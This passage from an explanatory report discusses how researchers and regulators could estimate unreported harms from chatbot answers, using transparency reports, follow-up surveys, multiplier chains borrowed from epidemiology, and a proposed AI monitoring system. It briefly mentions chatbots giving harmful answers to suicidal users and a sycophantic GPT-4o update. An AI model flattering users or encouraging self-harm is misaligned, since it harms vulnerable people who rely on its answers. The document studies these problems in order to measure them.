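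Donated chat histories will leave out some of the people who matter most. Anyone who died or became seriously ill can't donate, and relatives may not have the password. Others may delete their most embarrassing conversations first or refuse to donate. Teenagers may need a parent's consent, and those who have asked about self-harm might not want to request it. Conversations on a work account may belong to the employer, and those in a temporary or logged-out mode may leave no history to download.

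A provider could help measure this bias by inviting a random sample of users to donate their conversations. It could then compare those who agreed with those who didn't, for instance by language and by how often they asked about health, and publish only the totals. Researchers could give more weight to donors from groups that rarely agreed, but they still couldn't correct for conversations that donors had deleted.

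Researchers also need many donated conversations to capture rare harms. If 2,000 people each donate 25 conversations about health, and one conversation in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the researchers can expect about five cases. They would learn much more about wrong answers and what people do with them, since both are far more common than serious harm.

Public chat datasets are larger but contain less about each person. WildChat has about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models through a website and agreed to let researchers collect their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar number, from sites where visitors tried out and compared models. Anyone can download the data and check someone else's findings, which isn't possible with a provider's private logs. But people who know that strangers may read their messages are probably less likely to describe a rash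 or a failing marriage, and researchers can't contact anonymous users to ask what they did next. The datasets also go out of date. For example, the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof labelled ended in May 2024.

### Transparency reports

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. Each company would define the kinds of harmful output, explain how it looks for them, and state how often each kind occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and how well they work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these reports most urgent for general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and for tools used in areas like medicine, finance and law.

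Such a report would show how many questions people asked about a topic and what share got a wrong answer, which outsiders mostly don't know. A regulator would still need surveys to estimate how many people followed the wrong answers.

The cost should be manageable because a company needs to check only a sample. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to pick out conversations about medicine, law or money and having experts judge the answers. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 answers about medicines, the work would take about 670 hours and cost about $130,000 at $200 an hour. If they judged 2% of the answers dangerous, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.7%. Doing this in 20 languages would cost about $2.7 million. That is a lot for a start-up but little for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so a law could require these checks only from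 companies above a certain size.

Companies may also object that data about what people ask is commercially valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that publishing it might help competitors, but they think the market is too concentrated and that consumers would gain. A company could publish its error rate for questions about medicines without revealing how its model works. For other documents, California and New York already let developers black out trade secrets, but developers must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

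Each company would also set its own standards, which is a harder problem. If one counts a missing warning as dangerous and another doesn't, the stricter company will look worse. A workshop summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* called for clearer categories of harm and more standardised measurement. Companies could also let outside experts regrade a random part of each sample, which would make it harder to report a flattering figure.

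### Transcripts for patients and data for researchers

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to access their own health conversations. This would mainly help after somebody suspects a problem, and it wouldn't help users who have no idea that an answer harmed them. Many users can already download their history, so the right would add most where a company makes this difficult or deletes conversations early. It raises fewer privacy concerns than the other proposals because the user decides who sees the transcript, although an abusive partner or an insurer might pressure them to share it.

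Access for independent researchers could reveal those unnoticed cases. DeVerna and colleagues want direct, continuing access that covers every language and population a system serves. The nearest existing model is the EU's Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to public health. This covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a service that the EU has designated as very large. Google's search engine is designated, so its AI Overviews are probably covered.

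Researchers may not get data even when they have a legal right to it. DeVerna and colleagues report that platforms have done much less than EU law requires. A similar rule for chatbots would therefore need deadlines, and penalties for companies that stall.

The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots than for social media, where many posts are public. Deleting names doesn't reliably make chat logs anonymous, so one answer is to keep the logs on the provider's computers and let researchers analyze them there, taking away only totals that cover enough people. This costs money and makes rare harms harder to study. Someone other than the provider should decide which results researchers can take away, because the provider could block embarrassing ones in the name of privacy.

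### Asking users what happened

Providers could also send users follow-up questions, for example two weeks after they ask about chest pain. This would require no new law and, unlike the other proposals, would give the provider some evidence about outcomes.

If a provider asked 20,000 people and 4,000 replied, it could estimate the share who stayed at home to within about 1.5 percentage points, as long as those who replied were typical of everyone asked. To check this, it could offer a random part of the sample a small payment, or phone them, and see whether the extra replies changed the result.

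Many users would be unsettled to learn that a company remembered their chest pain. A notification on a shared phone could also reveal a pregnancy or a plan to leave a partner. The provider could reduce these risks by asking during the original conversation for permission to follow up, leaving the topic out of the notification and letting people opt out permanently. An outside body could collect the replies, so the company never had a list of users who had been ill.

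The follow-up could also prevent some of the harm it measures. If a man replies after two weeks that he stayed at home and still has chest pain, the app should tell him to get help immediately. His later outcome would no longer show the effect of the original answer alone, so the provider should record his reply before the app responds.

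## How can partial measurements be combined into one estimate?

A provider can count the questions people ask, an audit can estimate how many answers are wrong, and a follow-up survey can estimate how many users act on them. None of these figures alone measures how many people were harmed, but a researcher can multiply them along the chain from question to report.

| Step | Share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
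| People ask consequential questions | | 1,000,000 |
| The answer contains a harmful error | 5% | 50,000 |
| The user acts on it | 60% | 30,000 |
| Harm follows | 10% | 3,000 |
| Somebody reports the harm | 2% | 60 |

The 2% combines the last three steps of the chain, from noticing the harm to reporting it. The provider receives 60 reports, and the other 2,940 harms go unreported.

Without the chatbot, these people would have asked a search engine or a relative, and those sources also give wrong answers. If the other source gives a harmful error 3% of the time, and everything else is equal, 1,800 people would have come to harm anyway, so the chatbot's net effect is 1,200 extra harms. If that rate were 6%, 3,600 people would have come to harm, and the chatbot would have prevented 600 harms.

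The 1,200 is a difference between two totals, and the chatbot may harm many more people than that. Suppose the chatbot and the other source make their mistakes independently, and the same people would act on a wrong answer and suffer from it whichever source gave it. Only 90 people would then be harmed whichever source they used. The chatbot would harm 2,910 people who would otherwise have been fine and spare 1,710 whom the other source would have harmed.

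### Which number to measure first

Nobody knows these shares precisely. Suppose the evidence supports only ranges: 2% to 10% of answers contain a harmful error, users act on 40% to 75% of those errors, and 2% to 20% of those actions lead to harm. Multiplying the lowest values gives 160 harms per million answers, and multiplying the highest gives 15,000, about 94 times as many. The table shows how much the range would shrink if researchers learned one of the shares exactly.

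| What researchers learn | Possible harms | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 160 to 15,000 | 94 |
| Users act on 60% of errors | 240 to 12,000 | 50 |
| 5% of answers contain a harmful error | 400 to 7,500 | 19 |
| Harm follows in 10% of cases | 800 to 7,500 | 9 |

The share of cases in which harm follows contributes most to the spread, so other things being equal, researchers should measure it first.

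The full range is also wider than it needs to be, because all three shares are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. Suppose each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the three uncertainties are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplication becomes addition on that scale, so the variances add. The total then has a 95% range of about 370 to 6,500. About 64% of the variance comes from the share harmed, 31% from the error rate and 5% from the share who act.

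Cost can change which input should be studied first. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) describes how to calculate the expected gain in precision from learning one input exactly, which is the most that any study of that input alone could achieve. It also shows how to calculate the gain from a study of a particular size, which a funder can compare with the study's price. In the chatbot example, an audit that narrowed the error rate from 2–10% to 4–6% would cut the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 94 to 28. A follow-up study that narrowed the share harmed from 2–20% to 5–15% would cut it equally. The audit would probably be far cheaper, because experts can grade answers in a few weeks without finding out what happened to anyone.

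### Why multiplying averages can mislead

Each share in the chain should be measured among the people who got through the earlier steps. The 60%, for instance, should be the share of users who act on a harmful error after receiving one. A survey is more likely to measure how often people act on answers in general, and the two can differ because users check answers that look wrong. Suppose half of the 50,000 errors are obvious and half are plausible. If users act on 20% of the obvious ones and 60% of the plausible ones, 20,000 people act on an error instead of 30,000. If harm still follows in 10% of cases, there are 2,000 cases of harm instead of 3,000.

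Using averages can also underestimate the total harm. Vulnerable users, such as people with several illnesses, may ask questions that the chatbot is more likely to get wrong, and may be harmed more when they follow a wrong answer.

| | Vulnerable users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answers with a harmful error | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| Errors that users act on | 60% | 60% | 60% |
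| Chance that acting on an error causes harm | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| People harmed | 4,680 | 720 | 5,400 |

Multiplying the averages in the last column gives 3,000, but the true total is 5,400. The 10% harm rate is an average over everyone who asks. Vulnerable users are overrepresented among people who act on a wrong answer, so 18% of the people who act on one come to harm. Vulnerable users ask a fifth of the questions but suffer 87% of the harm. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the total for each group separately and adding the totals, but they need enough data on each group.

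The uncertainties in the error rate and the injury rate may also be linked, because both rates depend on what counts as a harmful error. An auditor who includes small mistakes will find more errors, but each will be less likely to hurt anyone. Combining the highest error rate from a broad definition with the highest injury rate from a narrow one would produce a total that neither definition supports.

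### How epidemiologists estimate hidden cases

US laboratories confirmed 43,677 cases of pandemic H1N1 flu by the end of July 2009. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) corrected this figure with a chain of multipliers like the one for salmonella in Australia. It estimated that there were 1.8 to 5.7 million cases, or about 41 to 130 for each confirmed one.

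Different places may have data on different steps between an AI answer and a harm. *The severity of pandemic H1N1 influenza in the United States* (Presanis, Lipsitch and colleagues, 2010) combined data from two cities. Milwaukee had tried to identify everyone who sought medical care for the flu, while New York had concentrated on hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths. An AI company and a hospital could combine their totals without exchanging names, but they would have to assume that the hospital's patients resemble the chatbot's users.

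A more ambitious method, multi-parameter evidence synthesis, fits many sources to one model at the same time. Presanis, Kirwan and colleagues (2019), in *Implications for HIV elimination by 2030 of recent trends in undiagnosed infection*, used it to estimate how many people in England had HIV without knowing it. For each group, such as gay and bisexual men of a certain age in London, the model contains a short chain:

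Undiagnosed infections = population × share in the group × share of the group with HIV × (1 − share of infections diagnosed)

No source records the undiagnosed infections, but many provide data on one or more of the terms. These include the census, a national survey of sexual behaviour, sexual health clinics, blood tests of people who inject drugs and a register of diagnosed patients. The model starts with a range of plausible values for each term, then gives more weight to combinations that fit all the data. This yields a range for the number of undiagnosed infections.

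Even a biased source can be useful in such a model. One survey recruited gay men at London venues. These men may have been at higher risk than average, so the survey would have overstated how common HIV was. Presanis and colleagues used it only to compare men who had recently been to a clinic with men who hadn't. Researchers could likewise use donated chat histories to compare medical questions with legal ones, but not to estimate the overall rate of harm.

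The estimated number of undiagnosed infections fell from 13,500 in 2012 (95% interval 9,800 to 20,200) to 6,900 in 2017 (4,900 to 10,700). The two intervals overlap slightly, but the model gave a 99.2% probability that the number had fallen. The total does not show how results differed between groups. Among people who inject drugs, the probability of a fall was only 26%, partly because the samples were small.

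*Modeling of the HIV infection epidemic in the Netherlands*, a similar study from 2012, criticises the common practice of using only as many sources as there are quantities to estimate. The study also used expert opinion where its data were biased, insufficient or inconsistent. Extra sources can narrow a range or reveal a mistake. In the chatbot example, the chain gives 160 to 15,000 harms. Suppose other evidence shows that people report between 0.5% and 5% of harms. The provider's 60 reports then imply between 1,200 and 12,000 harms, which rules out both ends of the first range.

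If the provider had instead received 2,000 reports, that would imply at least 40,000 harms. The chain allows no more than 15,000, so at least one input would have to be wrong, or many of the reports would have to be false. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) describes how to search a larger model for such conflicts, using HIV in Poland as an example. The method splits the model at each point where sources meet and tests whether the evidence on the two sides agrees.

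Different methods can give very different estimates. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* mentions a study of heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil, in which one method gave an estimate ten times as high as another. A full synthesis also takes a lot of work. *Estimating the number of people who inject drugs in Australia* recommends one but uses simple multipliers instead, which gave 68,000 to 118,000 people. England's HIV model could build on a nearly complete register of diagnosed patients, and I expect the lack of such data to be a bigger obstacle for AI harms than the statistics.

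### Worst-case bounds

When data are missing, researchers can also work out the lowest and highest totals that are logically possible. Suppose a provider asks 20,000 users what happened after they asked about chest pain. Of the 4,000 who reply, 200 (5%) had a bad outcome. Anywhere from none to all of the other 16,000 could have had one too, so the rate for the whole group lies between 1% and 81%.

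Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this reasoning to the early pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population. Without assumptions about the other 99.5%, the range for the share infected was more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable when most tests went to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also assumed that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

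That range is still very wide, but they think it is more informative than a precise figure that depends on assumptions nobody can justify. However, the assumption that narrowed the range for Illinois may not hold for chatbots. If users who didn't reply were no worse off than those who did, the rate of bad outcomes would be between 1% and 5%. But people who have died can't reply, and people who are seriously ill may be less likely to.

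A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) starts from the same worst-case range and narrows it by limiting how strongly testing favours infected people. The provider could similarly assume that bad outcomes are between half and twice as common among people who didn't reply, which would put the rate between 3% and 9%. Readers who find that assumption too generous can substitute their own limits and recalculate the range.

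### Tracking harm against exposure

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to establish whether a kind of AI harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

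1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source.
2. A combination of partial or indirect sources.
3. Experts' estimates of a plausible range.
4. No estimate, for example because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The chatbot example's range of 160 to 15,000 would only just avoid the fourth tier.

In the framework, a trend is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure isn't. When exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "receding" if harm per exposure is also falling. A trend that is too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

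The framework's main case study uses real data, much of it indirect, to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The analysts applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to the estimated number of US users of all the main chatbots. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of bad answers.

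| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad answers rose, but their share fell by almost half. After allowing for uncertainty in the four totals, the framework assigned weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

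This study counts each bad answer as a "harm", so the 4 million isn't a count of injured people. The analysts used the same 0.15% throughout, so the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which deliberately used difficult conversations. If bad answers were a tenth as common in both years as in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the share would still have fallen by almost half. But if the update mainly improved answers in difficult conversations, the true improvement would be smaller.

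The framework may also overstate some uncertainty. It treats errors in the estimates of harm and exposure as independent, but here the analysts calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers. An error in the 0.15% figure would therefore change both estimates by the same proportion and cancel out in their ratio.

Incident databases added little. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, which represented two harms. It found 12 for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase in harms came from two entries that described broad patterns, one based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users.

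The framework works better where companies have to report incidents. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The framework gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. It could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks or investment scams using deepfakes, mainly because nobody knows how many attempts there are.

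### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would continuously monitor an AI product. The system would take in the prompts the product receives, the answers it gives and any earlier interventions by the monitor. It would then give separate risk ratings for the product's data, hardware and model, and recommend an intervention. The underlying risks are "latent states", hidden quantities the system has to infer from behaviour.

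CENTRY predicts how the product will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, infers which component might explain it and updates its model. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently replies that two medicines need no special review. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.5.

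The example then assigns the data a risk rating of 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the other two ratings are low. CENTRY disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently. It predicts that the data's rating will fall to 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration. They prove many mathematical guarantees for CENTRY, but these depend on conditions such as accurate risk estimates and effective interventions. They haven't yet tested CENTRY experimentally, but they propose doing so by damaging one component, such as the data, and checking whether the right rating rises.

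CENTRY also wouldn't count silent harms, because it has access to the conversation but not to what happens to the user, and its ratings don't measure the number of injuries. Surprise alone would be a poor guide to risk, because a wrong answer about a medicine would no longer be surprising if the assistant had always given it. Banerjee and Raju recognise that an expected answer can still be risky, so CENTRY rates expected answers as well as surprising ones. But it needs evidence from experiments, audits or known outcomes to learn which behaviour is dangerous, and outcome data are missing for silent harms.

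### When to trust a trend

A trend can be reliable even when the level is unknown. If people report a constant share of harms, a fall from 60 reports to 30 suggests that harm has halved, whether that share is 2% or 5%. More generally:

Change in reports = change in harms × change in the share reported

Each change here is a ratio, such as 0.5 for a fall by half. The unknown share of harms that get reported cancels out of this ratio only if it stays the same. A lawsuit, a more visible feedback button or a new reporting law could change that share.

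An improvement in the chatbot could also change the share of harms that users report. Suppose a new model reduces the number of people harmed from 3,000 to 2,400, but its remaining errors are more plausible, so the share reported falls from 2% to 1%. The provider would see reports fall by 60%, from 60 to 24, although harm had fallen by only 20%.

False alarms distort the ratio between two measured rates. If a classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, then when the true rate halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, the flagged rate falls by only a third, from about 0.3% to 0.2%. The drop in percentage points is still about right, so researchers who expect a constant number of false alarms should compare differences instead of ratios, or first correct the rates for the classifier's errors.

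Changes in what people ask can also distort a trend, so researchers should compare rates within each topic and, where possible, within each group of users. They need to compare periods short enough to show temporary problems. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, so researchers comparing 2024 with 2025 could easily miss it.

A grader can rank two models fairly even if its absolute scores are too low, as long as it is equally strict with both and the models answer the same questions in the same week, through the apps that people use. The comparison fails if the grader prefers one model's style or misses the kind of error that one of them makes. Complaint counts are a much weaker basis for comparison because users may complain less about the model whose mistakes sound more convincing, even when the provider assigns users to models at random.

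A simple way to check a trend is to estimate how much the measurement would have had to change to produce it alone. A 10% fall in reports could easily happen because people became slightly less willing to report. For a 90% fall, that willingness would have had to fall to a tenth of its earlier level, which is much less likely unless the provider had removed the feedback button. When a provider replaces its grader, it can also run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a month, so that it doesn't mistake a stricter grader for a more dangerous chatbot.
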